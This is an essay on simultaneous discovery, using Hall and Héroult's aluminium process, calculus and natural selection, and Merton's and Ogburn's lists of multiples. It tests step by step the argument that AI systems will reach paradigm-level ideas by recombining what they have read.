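# Simultaneous discovery, the adjacent possible, and whether AI can reach breakthrough ideas by recombination

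## The argument and the terms it uses

Simultaneous discovery, also known as multiple discovery, happens when people working independently arrive at the same finding or invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, independently developed the modern way of making aluminium. On February 23, 1886, in a woodshed in Oberlin, Ohio, Hall, a young graduate, produced small globules of the metal by running an electric current for several hours through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite, a compound of sodium, aluminium and fluorine. Exactly two months later, according to the American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum*, France granted Héroult a patent on a comparable process. To get an American patent, Hall had to prove, partly with two postmarked letters to his brother, that he had made the metal before the date of the French patent.

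Chemists had known how to isolate aluminium since the 1820s, but for sixty years nobody found a cheap way to do it. Running a current through an aluminium salt in water yields aluminium hydroxide instead of metal, and the Science History Institute notes that attempts to use electricity failed repeatedly. Then Hall and Héroult, both born in 1863, solved the problem in the same year with the same solvent. The Electrochemical Society describes Hall as a studious worker who went step by step, and Héroult as an intuitive thinker whose school of mines dismissed him after a year because he spent his time thinking about aluminium. If a discovery depended on the peculiar gifts of one mind, two such different men would be unlikely to make the same one at the same time.

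The American Chemical Society's answer is that several circumstances had come together. Many inventors knew that cheap aluminium would be valuable, electrochemistry was maturing into an applied science, manufacturers were developing large dynamos, and chemists had grown interested in fluorine compounds. The list is plausible, but it was made in hindsight, and the circumstances did not all contribute in the same way. Hall had no dynamo and used batteries with zinc electrodes that he cast by hand, consuming about a pound of zinc for each ounce of aluminium. Dynamos can therefore have mattered to him only as a future source of power.

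Sociologists have collected cases like this for a century, and a common interpretation is that discoveries become likely once everything they depend on exists. This matters for artificial intelligence because a language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text, has taken in far more existing ideas than any scientist could. Whether such systems should therefore come up with ideas on the scale of calculus or natural selection depends on several steps of argument and on what a few terms mean.

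### The terms

A *multiple* is a discovery that two or more people or groups make independently. The term comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he also counted discoveries made years apart, as when a scientist unknowingly repeats an earlier finding. When the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish died, nobody else knew of many of his findings, and other people made them again.

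A *singleton* is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or group made. The qualification is needed because publishing a discovery usually stops other people from making it. In 1961, Merton even proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*.

A discovery's *ingredients* are the concepts, methods, data, instruments and questions needed to make it. Hall's are unusually easy to trace. He knew from a report in *Scientific American* that Richard Grätzel had obtained magnesium by passing a current through molten magnesium chloride, and he knew that fluoride salts, unlike chlorides, do not absorb water from the air. He had a second-hand gasoline stove, which he converted into a hotter furnace. He got the question from his teacher, Frank Fanning Jewett, who predicted in a lecture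 that whoever could extract aluminum economically from its oxide would make a fortune.

*Recombination* means making a new idea by joining ideas, methods or parts that already exist. Hall's process fits this definition if it is described briefly, as Grätzel's method with a different salt and a different metal.

The *adjacent possible* is everything not yet made that is one step from what already exists. The term comes from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, and Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, explain the step as a single act of combination. What counts as a single act is a matter of judgement. Hall began with aluminium fluoride in water, which gave him only hydrogen and aluminium hydroxide. His furnace could not melt calcium, aluminium or magnesium fluoride. Potassium and sodium fluorides melted but dissolved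 too little oxide. Cryolite dissolved plenty, but the first runs with it still failed, probably because silicates from the clay crucible caused silicon to deposit instead of aluminium. He then lined the crucible with graphite, added aluminium fluoride to lower the melting point, and got globules of aluminium. Someone reading about this in a textbook could count it as one step beyond Grätzel, though to Hall it must have seemed like about six.

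A *paradigm-level idea* changes the concepts, problems and standards of a field, rather than solving a problem within them. "Paradigm" is Thomas Kuhn's word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used it both for the whole set of beliefs, values, instruments and techniques that a scientific community shares and, more narrowly, for the model solutions that its members imitate. Hall and Héroult's process for smelting aluminium was important to industry, but it solved a problem that chemists could already state, so it was not a paradigm-level idea. *Breakthrough* is a looser word for any very important discovery, including both aluminium smelting and natural selection.

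### The five steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Several people, working independently, made many of the great breakthroughs.
2. The best explanation is that the ingredients of those breakthroughs had come into place.
3. So breakthroughs are recombinations of what already exists.
4. AI systems have read more of what exists than any person has.
5. So AI systems will reach paradigm-level ideas as readily as people do.

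Step 1 is a claim about how common multiples are among breakthroughs, which a list of multiples cannot establish. The economist Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that the well-known lists show only that several people *can* have the same idea, because their compilers never surveyed discoveries as a whole. The famous cases may be unrepresentative because a problem that everybody knows is important attracts many people, and so produces more ties. The word "same" is also imprecise. Merton wrote of similar discoveries, and the more loosely a historian describes two findings, the more alike they look.

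Merton's reply to the worry about unrepresentative cases, as the historian John Hedley Brooke recounts it, was that scientists' concern for priority shows they expect to be beaten, so every singleton would have been a multiple if the first discoverer hadn't published. This may well be true of many singletons, but it is hard to test as a claim about all of them, because no singleton in the record could count against it. Evidence would have to come from cases where the first discovery stayed hidden, or where two groups of researchers lost contact, so that a second discovery could happen.

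Even if multiples turn out to be common among breakthroughs, chance could explain them instead of the explanation in step 2. With thousands of investigators at work on thousands of problems, some will reach the same result in the same year even if no particular result was bound to appear then. Both explanations require the discovery to be within reach, but they differ over how probable it was once its ingredients existed. The historical record is a poor guide to that probability, because historians usually don't know how many people worked on the same problem and failed. Merton thought that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem, but he added that the inevitability holds only under conditions that nobody had properly identified.

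Merton's version of step 2 also has two parts, accumulated knowledge and attention, and attention is easy to overlook when people speak only of ingredients being in place. Guilbeault and colleagues broaden the idea of what must be in place further, drawing on the historian Paul Forman's 1971 argument that the revolt against causality and determinism in German culture after 1918 made physicists readier to conceive and accept an indeterministic quantum mechanics. If Forman was right, an intellectual mood can be an ingredient that an inventory of techniques and data would not include.

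Step 3 follows less directly from step 2 than it seems to. A discovery can depend on existing ingredients and still need something more, often a new fact about the world. Hall could have got the idea of a fluoride melt from reading, but he established that molten cryolite dissolves more than 25 per cent by weight of aluminium oxide by melting some, early in February 1886. He repeated the test the next day with his sister Julia as witness. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives an older case, Newton's theory of the Moon's motion, which promised a way of finding longitude at sea. Newton had the theoretical framework, but the accuracy of astronomical measurements limited what he could do with it. A defender of step 3 can count a new observation as one more ingredient. But then the ingredients did not all exist beforehand, and the claim that they did is what makes reading look sufficient.

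Guilbeault and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to steps 1 to 3, allow a different exception. They take repeated simultaneous discoveries as a sign that the space of possibilities leads very different minds to the same ideas, as with the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers on the same day in 1876. But they concede that some innovations change the dimensions of that space, as when somebody puts an existing tool to a use nobody had made it for, and that explaining and predicting these innovations remains a central problem. They do not say how many paradigm-level ideas do this. If most do, the pattern seen in simultaneous discoveries could be real but not hold for the paradigm-level ideas that step 5 concerns.

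Step 4 is safe as a claim about quantity of text. But the conclusion also requires that what AI systems have read includes the ingredients of the next breakthrough, and people do not write everything down. Hall's silicon deposit is a small example. He could tell that the grey stuff on his electrode was not aluminium because he had seen the sample that Jewett owned and displayed in his lectures. The American Chemical Society thinks Hall might have been slower to understand the false result without it. The graphite that solved the problem came from a large rod, and Brush Electric, in nearby Cleveland, was a source of such rods. Reading every chemistry journal of 1885 would not have given someone the sample or the rod. But a printed description of the metal's shine might have served Hall nearly as well as the sample did, and how many unwritten ingredients have written substitutes is an open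 question.

Guilbeault and colleagues review a broader doubt about step 4. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system with access only to the form of language cannot connect its words to the world, however much text it learns from. Researchers still dispute this. Current systems also learn from images and other data, which weakens the argument's premise, though Guilbeault and colleagues cite evidence that these systems handle such data in a qualitatively different way from humans.

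The meaning of step 5 depends heavily on which people it refers to. Almost no individual scientist has had a paradigm-level idea. Scientific communities occasionally have them after many people have worked for a long time, but nobody knows how many attempts each success takes, because nobody counted the failures. An AI system exactly as good as one capable researcher would satisfy step 5 on one reading, yet produce no such idea in decades of work. Comparing an AI system with a whole community would require specifying how many copies are running, for how long, and who chooses their problems.

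Finding a combination also differs from recognising its worth. Any large stock of ideas allows far more combinations than anyone could examine, and most of them are worthless. A success is easy to spot when the problem is known in advance. Hall, for example, tested his globules with hydrochloric acid and took them to Jewett, who confirmed that they were aluminium. Clancy finds the real fragility of science in ideas that turn out to be important but did not look important beforehand, so few people pursue them. An AI system could generate such an idea among thousands of others and fail to select it.

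The trouble may be worse for paradigms, if Kuhn was right about them. In ordinary research, scientists judge new solutions against their field's model solutions. Kuhn held that when the paradigm itself is in question, there are no rules for weighing puzzles and their solutions against one another, and reason does not compel the choice. A system that had learned its standards from the existing literature would then judge a new framework by the old one's standards, but so would most scientists. Kuhn thought that scientific training instils commitment to the shared framework, and that ordinary research could not succeed without that commitment. The handicap counts against step 5 only if people have some way of overcoming it that reading does not provide.

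## Calculus and natural selection, 1660s to 1859

Calculus and natural selection are the standard examples of simultaneous discovery. They suit the argument better than aluminium because both were paradigm-level ideas. Calculus gave mathematicians a general way to handle curves that the best earlier method had excluded, and natural selection explained, without a designer, why living things fit their surroundings. The discoverers also left many papers, so historians can often tell what each man had read before he had the idea.

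### What a reader could find in 1665

Calculus deals with how steep a curve is at a given point and how much area lies under it. The steepness is the slope of the tangent, the straight line that just touches the curve at that point. By the 1660s mathematicians could find tangents and areas for many particular curves. René Descartes had shown in his *Géométrie* of 1637 how to describe a curve by an equation between two coordinates, so that it could be studied with algebra. Pierre de Fermat found tangents and highest points by giving the unknown a small increase, dividing the resulting change by that increase, and then setting the increase to zero. Bonaventura Cavalieri treated an area as infinitely many parallel lines, and John Wallis, in a book of 1656, replaced the lines with sums of numbers. Isaac Barrow, a professor at Cambridge, treated curves as the paths of moving points.

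Mathematicians had even found that finding areas reverses finding tangents, which links the two questions. In *A brief introduction to the mathematical work of Isaac Newton*, Guicciardini (2016) credits Evangelista Torricelli, James Gregory, Hendrick van Heuraet and Barrow with theorems to this effect.

Isaac Newton got most of this from very few books. Guicciardini lists six that Newton annotated in the 1660s, including two by Wallis and a Latin edition of Descartes with long commentaries by Dutch mathematicians. According to the encyclopedia entry *Newton, Isaac*, he seems to have written out his mathematics at Trinity College, where he could use the college and university libraries, and then gone back to Lincolnshire to polish it. This differs from the legend that he invented calculus alone in the country while the university was closed because of plague.

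Other mathematicians also faced Newton's problem. Descartes had admitted only curves with algebraic equations into geometry. He had excluded "mechanical" curves as inexact, including the logarithmic curve and the cycloid, the path of a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. But Christiaan Huygens needed the cycloid for his work on clocks, and navigators and astronomers needed logarithms. Guicciardini writes that the most perceptive mathematicians of Newton's generation understood that the next step was a method for the excluded curves.

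### One curve in three manners

Take the parabola y = x², and ask for its steepness at any point and the area under it from 0 to x.

A somewhat modernised version of Fermat's method finds the slope of the curve y = x² by increasing x by a small amount E. The height grows from x² to x² + 2xE + E², so the rise divided by E is 2x + E. Setting E to zero leaves 2x. For the area, Wallis added the heights of the curve at equal steps, which are 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on, and divided the total by the sum of the same number of heights all equal to the last one. The ratio is 1/2 with two heights, 5/12 with three and 7/18 with four. These exceed 1/3 by 1/6, 1/12 and 1/18, and the excess keeps shrinking towards zero. So the area under the curve is a third of the rectangle that encloses it, or x³/3.

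Newton treated x and y as quantities that flow in time. He called their speeds fluxions, and in his early work he wrote them as single letters, say p for the speed of x and q for the speed of y. In a tiny moment of time o, x becomes x + po and y becomes y + qo. The equation of the curve must still hold, so

y + qo = x² + 2xpo + p²o².

Newton subtracted y = x², divided by o to get q = 2xp + p²o, and ignored the term that still contained o. The slope of the curve, q/p, is therefore 2x. The area under the curve grows as the vertical line bounding it moves to the right, at a rate equal to the line's height times the speed of x, which is x²p. To find the area, he needed a quantity with that fluxion. Applying the tangent procedure to x³ gives 3x²p, so the area is x³/3.

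Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote dx for a very small difference in x and worked out rules for such differences. His rule for a product is d(xv) = x dv + v dx. If v = x, then d(x²) = 2x dx, so the steepness dy/dx of the curve y = x² is 2x. He treated the area under the curve as the sum of thin strips of height x² and width dx, and wrote it with a long S, as ∫x² dx. Since d(x³) = 3x² dx, the sum is x³/3.

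All three methods give a steepness of 6 and an area of 9 at x = 3. The general methods don't improve the answer for a parabola, where Newton's and Fermat's steps for the tangent are almost the same, but they help with harder curves. The Garden of Archimedes' *Newton and Leibniz*, a mathematics museum's history of the subject, explains that Fermat had to simplify the whole equation before he could divide by E, so roots and complicated fractions soon became obstacles. Newton and Leibniz each made finding the fluxion or differential a separate step from using it, so mathematicians could break a complicated expression into parts, apply a rule to each, and combine the results.

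In *A New Method for Finding Maxima and Minima* (1684), Leibniz included a problem that shows how his rules differ from Fermat's procedure. The problem is to find where light going from a point in air to a point in water should cross the surface so that the total difficulty of its path is smallest. Each of the two distances is a square root. Fermat's procedure would need both roots cleared first, whereas Leibniz's rules handle each root directly and give the law of refraction almost at once. Leibniz remarked that other learned men had reached the result by roundabout ways, while someone skilled in his calculus could do it in three lines. He added a problem that Florimond de Beaune had set and Descartes had not solved, which was to find a curve with a particular constant relation to its tangent. The answer was the logarithmic curve, which Descartes's standards had kept out of geometry.

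Newton took a different route to the excluded curves. In the winter of 1664–5 he found how to expand expressions such as square roots into infinite series. He tabulated the known coefficients for whole-number powers and filled in the gaps, a step Guicciardini calls "an act of faith". With a series for the cycloid, he could find its area term by term. By 1665–6 he had also drawn up tables of curves with the slopes of their tangents, which he could read backwards to get areas.

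Guicciardini considers this use of the link between tangents and areas to be what was new in Newton and Leibniz. Barrow had proved the link as a theorem of geometry and sketched the tangent procedure in his lectures, but he did not combine the two into a method of calculation. This fits the definition of recombination well, since both parts existed and Newton and Leibniz joined them. The symbols and the rules for combining them are harder to describe as recombination, because nobody before had treated taking differences as an operation in its own right, to which one could apply algebra.

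### How far Leibniz was independent

Newton had his method by October 1666, the date of his manuscript *The October 1666 Tract on Fluxions*, now in Cambridge University Library. He wrote a short account of his series, *De analysi*, in 1669 and a full treatise in 1671, but *De analysi* did not appear in print until 1711 and the treatise until 1736, after his death. His first full account of fluxions in print came out in 1704. Leibniz began serious mathematics in Paris in 1672. The Mathematical Association of America dates his product rule to November 1675 and his power rule to the autumn of 1676. He published his calculus in 1684.

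Newton developed calculus about nine years before Leibniz, but Leibniz published it twenty years before Newton did. Between 1666 and 1684 most of Europe could not have learned the method from Newton. Largely hidden first discoveries like this one can be used to test Merton's claim about singletons.

It did not stay completely hidden, though. Leibniz visited London early in 1673 and again in October 1676, and corresponded with Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society. Newton sent Leibniz two letters through Oldenburg, dated 13 June and 24 October 1676. They explained a good deal about series but hid the central problem of fluxions in an anagram. In drafts he later wrote in his own defence, which The Newton Project has transcribed, Newton added that in 1676 Leibniz had received a copy of a 1672 letter describing the general method, with an example of drawing tangents. During Leibniz's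 second visit to London, John Collins, who collected and circulated mathematical papers, showed him *De analysi* without Newton's knowledge. According to *The Newton Leibniz Priority Dispute*, Leibniz took thirteen pages of notes on series and none on the calculus.

Newton's two letters, the copy of the 1672 letter and the second visit all date from 1676, after Leibniz had written down his integral sign and his product rule. Earlier events are more awkward for Leibniz. In May 1675 somebody sent a copy of *De analysi* to his friend Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who then came from England to Paris and met Leibniz several times in October. The integral sign first appears in Leibniz's papers at the end of that month. Critics add that Leibniz back-dated and altered some of his notes.

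The Paris manuscripts still make copying an unlikely explanation, because they show Leibniz developing the method over more than two years. In the summer of 1673 he wrote out over 150 equations relating areas connected with the circle. Several times that year he forgot to halve a sum, an error that someone working from a finished method would have had little reason to make. When he recorded a simple case of the product rule in the new notation, he remarked that nothing new followed from it because he already had the result, and he had in fact been using an equivalent statement about areas since the spring of 1673. He also began with sequences of numbers and the differences between neighbouring terms, whereas Newton began with motion and speed.

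Leibniz's early record also supports his independence, because he kept discovering things that other people already had. In 1672 Huygens asked him to find the sum 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 and so on, and he did, unaware that Pietro Mengoli had published it in 1650. In London the mathematician John Pell told him that François Regnauld had anticipated his method of differences. He also found the series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 and so on for π/4 before learning that Gregory had it. He was a gifted newcomer reading his way quickly to the edge of the subject, and he reached the same results as earlier mathematicians along the way.

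In 1712 a committee of the Royal Society judged that Newton was the first inventor of calculus. Newton, the society's president, wrote the committee's report himself, and nobody asked Leibniz for his side. Newton did come first, but this doesn't show that Leibniz copied him, and historians now generally accept that the two men invented calculus independently.

Newton and Leibniz worked independently of each other but drew on much the same literature. In another draft, transcribed by The Newton Project, Newton wrote that Barrow's lectures on generating figures by motion might have "put me upon taking these things into consideration". Leibniz bought Barrow's book on his first London visit and underlined the passage about generating curves by motion. In August 1673, when he already owned the book, he wrote down a theorem equivalent to Barrow's on areas and tangents. Historians cannot tell whether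 he had worked it out or read it. He later noted beside one of Barrow's results that he had known it for some time.

The importance of the common stock of ideas can be overstated. *DD Calculus* (2014) reports a view from 1998 that the question of plagiarism is hardly valid, because other people had developed the ideas of calculus before Newton or Leibniz. Tschirnhaus similarly told Leibniz at the time that the calculus contained nothing essentially new compared with Barrow. That would be a fair verdict on the theorems, but Leibniz's paper let a competent reader find the law of refraction in three lines, which Barrow's book did not.

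Not everyone who had the ingredients of calculus invented it. Barrow had more of them than anyone else in 1665, but he gave up his chair in 1669 and then largely abandoned mathematics. Huygens, who guided Leibniz's reading, knew the literature as well as anyone alive but preferred to treat the cycloid by pure geometry. Wallis and Fermat had parts of the method and did not generalise them. In Guicciardini's judgement, Gregory was developing results similar to Newton's, but he died in 1675 at 36. One could count two successes, or nearly three, among perhaps seven or eight well-placed people. That high rate suggests that calculus would have arrived without either Newton or Leibniz, though the count covers only people distinguished enough for historians to remember.

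Newton's delay in publishing his calculus bears on whether a discoverer can recognise a new framework's worth. His reasons included a bitter quarrel over his theory of colours and a depressed book trade after the Great Fire of London. Guicciardini also stresses Newton's standards for mathematics, which he wanted to bring certainty to natural philosophy. Newton's own method relied on guessed patterns and on quantities that he treated first as nonzero and then as zero. By the standards of ancient geometry, which he admired, it could find results but not prove them, yet he used it for decades.

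### What Darwin and Wallace had

The argument for natural selection is short. Living things produce more offspring than can survive. The offspring differ, and some of the differences help them survive and breed. Offspring tend to inherit their parents' differences, so the helpful ones accumulate over generations, and in enough time a population can change into a new species. The reasoning needs no instruments and no mathematics beyond multiplication. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley's first reaction was that he had been extremely stupid not to think of it.

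The two most important printed sources that Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace shared were books by Thomas Malthus and Charles Lyell. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus argued that human population, if unchecked, grows faster than the food supply, so hunger and disease must limit it. Lyell's *Principles of Geology* (1830–33) explained the earth's features by slow causes acting over immense periods, which gave small changes time to add up. Neither Darwin nor Wallace had a sound theory of inheritance, which came later with Gregor Mendel, but they needed only the fact that offspring resemble their parents, which breeders and parents could see.

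The other main ingredient came from collecting. Darwin sailed on the *Beagle* from 1831 to 1836. Early in 1837 the ornithologist John Gould examined his specimens and told him that some Galápagos birds he had taken for several different kinds were all closely related finches, and that mockingbirds from different islands were separate species. Darwin opened his first notebook on how species change that summer. In September 1838 he read Malthus, for amusement as he later recalled, and saw that population pressure would preserve favourable variations and destroy the rest. He sketched the theory in pencil in 1842 and wrote a long essay in 1844, but waited until May 1856 to begin the big book he meant to publish.

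Wallace made his living collecting and selling specimens. He had read Malthus in his early twenties, and by 1845 a popular, anonymous book, *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, had persuaded him that species change. He went to the Amazon in 1848 partly to find out how. In 1855, working in the islands of South-East Asia, he published a paper arguing that every new species appears close, in place and time, to an existing species that resembles it. In February 1858, during a bout of fever, he remembered Malthus and thought of natural selection as the mechanism. He sent an essay on the idea to Darwin, who received it on 18 June.

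Darwin told Lyell that if Wallace had seen his 1842 sketch, he "could not have made a better short abstract". Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker arranged for the Linnean Society in London to hear both men's work on 1 July 1858. The joint paper included part of Darwin's 1844 essay and an outline he had sent to the American botanist Asa Gray in 1857, which provided dated evidence that he hadn't taken the idea from Wallace. Wallace had read Darwin's account of the *Beagle* voyage and knew from letters that he was working on species, but Darwin had not told him the mechanism. The journal printed the papers that August, and *On the Origin of Species* followed on 24 November 1859.

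### How alike the two theories were

Darwin's remark about the abstract makes the two theories sound more alike than they were. Darwin built his case on artificial selection, arguing that if pigeon fanciers can produce strikingly different birds in a few generations by choosing which ones breed, nature can do more because it has had far longer. Wallace rejected this comparison. Opponents of evolution argued that domestic breeds return to the wild type when they run free, so varieties can never become species. Wallace replied that domestic animals live in such unnatural conditions that we can infer nothing about wild animals from them. He compared natural selection with the governor of a steam engine, which corrects irregularities before they become noticeable.

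Darwin and Wallace may also have differed over what competes. Darwin wrote mainly of individuals with slight advantages over others of their kind. The historian Peter Bowler and some others read Wallace's essay as mainly about varieties, with a better-adapted local form displacing its parent form as a group. Other historians find competition between individuals in the same essay, and Wallace used the word "variety" loosely enough to allow either reading. Both men explained adaptation in the same way, but whether that is enough to make this a simultaneous discovery depends on how strictly one counts. On a stricter count, they had two different theories built on one shared principle.

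A third person, the Scottish landowner and fruit grower Patrick Matthew, published the idea in 1831 in *On Naval Timber and Arboriculture*, a book on growing trees for warships. In scattered passages, mostly in the appendix, he wrote that nature produces far more young than can live, that those best suited to their circumstances survive, and that descendants of one stock may so become different species. Almost nobody noticed. In 1860 he wrote to the *Gardeners' Chronicle* to claim the idea, and Darwin agreed in print that Matthew had anticipated him by many years, but added that nobody would be surprised that naturalists had missed it there. Matthew explained that the principle had struck him as self-evident, and "to me it did not appear a discovery".

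Matthew had the idea seven years before Darwin but did not see its importance. The importance of the joint paper was nearly missed too. In his address the following spring, the president of the Linnean Society said that the past year had not brought any of the striking discoveries that revolutionise a science. Naturalists began to argue over natural selection in earnest only when *On the Origin of Species* set out the evidence from breeding, fossils, embryos and the distribution of species. If a paradigm-level idea is one that changes a field, Matthew's sentences were not yet one, although they contained the same principle.

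### Which ingredients came from books

One reading of these histories is that whoever happened to have the ingredients made the discovery. The other is that certain people supplied something most of their contemporaries could not. Merton's claim that multiple discoveries are the rule fits the first reading. Pievani, in *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, leans towards the second. He accepts that Darwin and Wallace converged to an astonishing degree, but asks what they would have discovered without their travels. He also warns that hindsight makes lucky accidents look like necessary steps, and that nobody knows how many other routes led to the same discovery.

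The first reading fits calculus well. Nearly everything that Newton and Leibniz needed was in print, and Leibniz went from knowing almost no advanced mathematics to inventing calculus in about three years, mostly by reading. Huygens also told him what to read and set him problems, and according to *How Leibniz read Pascal's Geometry*, he had privileged access in 1675 and 1676 to unpublished manuscripts by Blaise Pascal. None of this help seems essential, since Newton managed without it. If a system could have reached any paradigm-level idea from the existing literature alone, without observing the world, calculus is a good candidate.

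Matthew's example shows that someone could reach the principle of natural selection without a voyage, from common knowledge about crowding and breeding and practical experience with trees. This partly answers Pievani's question about the travels, since finding the mechanism did not depend on them, but making the case for it did. Some of the evidence was available in print, in travellers' reports and breeders' manuals. Darwin added what he and Gould had learned from his own specimens, and eight years of dissecting barnacles, which showed him how much individuals of one species vary. Wallace added years of noting exactly which island each bird and beetle came from. Much of this information was not available anywhere until they collected it.

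Far more people could have made this step and did not than in the case of calculus. Malthus's essay had gone through six editions by 1826, and educated people argued about it constantly. Most British naturalists of the 1840s knew Lyell's book. Huxley had made a long voyage as a ship's surgeon. Henry Walter Bates went to the Amazon with Wallace and collected there for eleven years. Edward Blyth wrote in the 1830s about the struggle for existence among animals, but thought it kept species true to type by weeding out deviants. Lyell described species competing for space and driving one another to extinction, but spent much of his second volume arguing that species do not change into new ones.

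One explanation for why Lyell and Blyth didn't reach Darwin's theory is that they didn't believe species changed, so they didn't ask how. Few people had both the question and the mechanism, but the philosopher Herbert Spencer did. In 1852 he published, within months of each other, a defence of evolution and an essay on population in which he wrote that those who survive the pressure of numbers are the select of their generation. He applied this mechanism only to the improvement of human beings.

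Wallace is a more telling case because he did eventually reach the idea. By 1848 he had read Malthus and Lyell, believed that species change, and was on his way to the tropics to learn how. He then took ten years to combine these ingredients. Darwin read Malthus little more than a year after starting his first notebook on species change, and he had not read him with that question in mind before. Wallace's delay counts against inferring from the coincidence of 1858 that the idea was bound to come quickly once its ingredients were in place.

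## Lists, theories and chance, 1922 to the 1980s

Two cases, calculus and natural selection, cannot show how often discoveries have more than one discoverer, so sociologists collected examples in large numbers. Their lists led to an argument about what the examples had in common, and later to an explanation that relied on little more than chance.

### The list of 1922

William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas published the best-known early list of simultaneous discoveries in their 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The list has 148 cases, according to the cosmologist James Peebles in *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024). They came from published histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics, electricity, physiology, biology, psychology and mechanical invention. A typical entry names a discovery and gives a date for each discoverer. For example, Ogburn and Thomas list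 four observers of sunspots in 1611, and date both Carl Scheele's and Joseph Priestley's discovery of oxygen to 1774.

Ogburn and Thomas wanted to use the list as evidence about what causes inventions. They reasoned that an invention needs able people and a culture that already contains its parts. Inborn ability in a large population changes very slowly, so it can't explain why one century produces many more inventions than another, but the stock of parts changes quickly. If people in different countries also keep making the same invention, able people are probably not in short supply. Ogburn (1922), in *Social Change*, built a general theory on this contrast between slow biological change and fast cultural change. According to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), he became as important to the sociology of technology as Merton was to the sociology of science.

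Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the steamboat was inevitable once there were boats and steam engines. But boats are prehistoric and Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, while Robert Fulton's commercially successful steamboat did not run until 1807. For most of the time between, engines were too heavy and burned too much coal to be useful on a river. The missing ingredient was a better engine, which is easy to overlook because "the steam engine" can mean either the early engines or the improved ones.

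The list is also limited because they compiled it from histories, which report successes. Its 148 cases include, for example, no one who had a boat and an engine but failed to combine them.

### Merton turns the question round

Forty years later Merton complained that the study of multiple discoveries had hardly advanced. He wrote that people had noticed multiples for centuries and had drawn the same conclusion each time without developing it, which made the theory itself a multiple discovery. His examples included the historian Macaulay, the philosopher Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein, and he traced the main elements of the idea back to Francis Bacon.

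In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Merton reported on 264 multiples that he and his colleague Elinor Barber had examined closely. Two people had made 179 of them, three people 51, four people 17 and five people 6. The remaining 11 had six or more discoverers. From this he argued that historians had been trying to explain multiples when they should have been explaining singletons, the discoveries made by one person. He called singletons "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). His usual explanation was that one person had published and so stopped everyone else from making the same discovery, and he called these cases forestalled multiples.

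His evidence took several forms. Some apparent singletons repeated work that an earlier discoverer had left unpublished. Carl Friedrich Gauss, for instance, kept his non-Euclidean geometry largely to himself, and Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai each published one around 1830. Scientists also reported in print that they had abandoned a project after learning that someone else had finished it, or had found the earlier paper only after finishing their own work. Lord Kelvin acknowledged in his writings that at least 32 of his discoveries had also been made by others, about thirty people in all.

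Merton used Kelvin's record to revise the idea of genius. The old argument had set great individuals against circumstances. He proposed that a genius is a person whose discoveries others would have made anyway, but only many people between them. On this view, Kelvin did the work of a considerable number of less gifted scientists. This concedes more to the individual than it first appears to, because those scientists might take decades longer, or might never all appear. Kelvin's 32 known multiples are also weaker evidence than the number suggests. He published more than 600 papers, so the multiples show that a genius takes part in simultaneous discoveries, but not whether others would have made the rest of his. On the other hand, he could acknowledge only the duplicates he had heard of, so there may have been more.

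Merton relied most on evidence of how scientists behave. They hurry into print, hide unfinished work, and deposit sealed and dated notes with academies, as people would if they thought somebody was close behind. They do this even when they deny it. Merton's rule of thumb was that whenever a biography says its subject was indifferent to priority, a fight over priority will follow not many pages later. For example, one book about the surgeon William Halsted quotes Harvey Cushing's description of him as indifferent to such matters. About twenty pages later, it prints a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years.

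Scientists' expectations also seem to have changed. In Merton's collection, 92 per cent of the multiples from before 1700 led to a fight over priority, compared with 33 per cent of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton thought that scientists had come to accept multiples as a normal hazard of the work.

This evidence shows what scientists believe, and they are well placed to know how crowded their own problem is. But people race on problems that others can see, and the cases that matter most for paradigm-level ideas fit Merton's picture badly. Newton left his calculus unpublished for decades. Darwin kept natural selection largely to himself for twenty years, even though Lyell warned him in 1856 that someone might get there first. Darwin cared about priority, since he minded very much when Wallace's essay came, but he had not acted as if he expected anyone else to reach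 the idea.

### Whether anything could refute him

Merton claimed that all discoveries are "in principle" multiples. Ione (1999) gives the usual example in *Multiple Discovery*. Believers in multiples hold that all of Einstein's discoveries would have happened without him, though they might have taken more time and more minds. Without a time limit, nothing could count against this claim, because any true statement about the world that people are able to find will eventually be found if they keep looking.

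Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable can be tested once it includes a time limit. Unpublished discoveries show how long others took to make them again, and Cavendish left several. He tested the law of electrical force in the early 1770s, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it little more than a decade later, in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish also found that the current through a conductor is proportional to the voltage, which Georg Ohm published 46 years later, in 1827. Both cases support Merton if "inevitable" means "within a working lifetime", but the second does not if it means "within a few years of the ingredients being in place".

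Hidden discoveries are also a biased sample. Historians recognised what Cavendish had done because Coulomb and Ohm had since done it. If a notebook contained an idea that nobody has had again, historians would probably overlook it or take it for nonsense.

### Whether the co-discoverers found the same thing

Other critics attacked the entries in the lists, arguing that the supposed co-discoverers had often found different things. Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons designed steam turbines in the 1880s that were not interchangeable, although the turbine appears to be a double invention. De Laval's machine drove a single wheel with fast jets of steam, while Parsons passed the steam through many wheels in succession so that each took a little of its energy.

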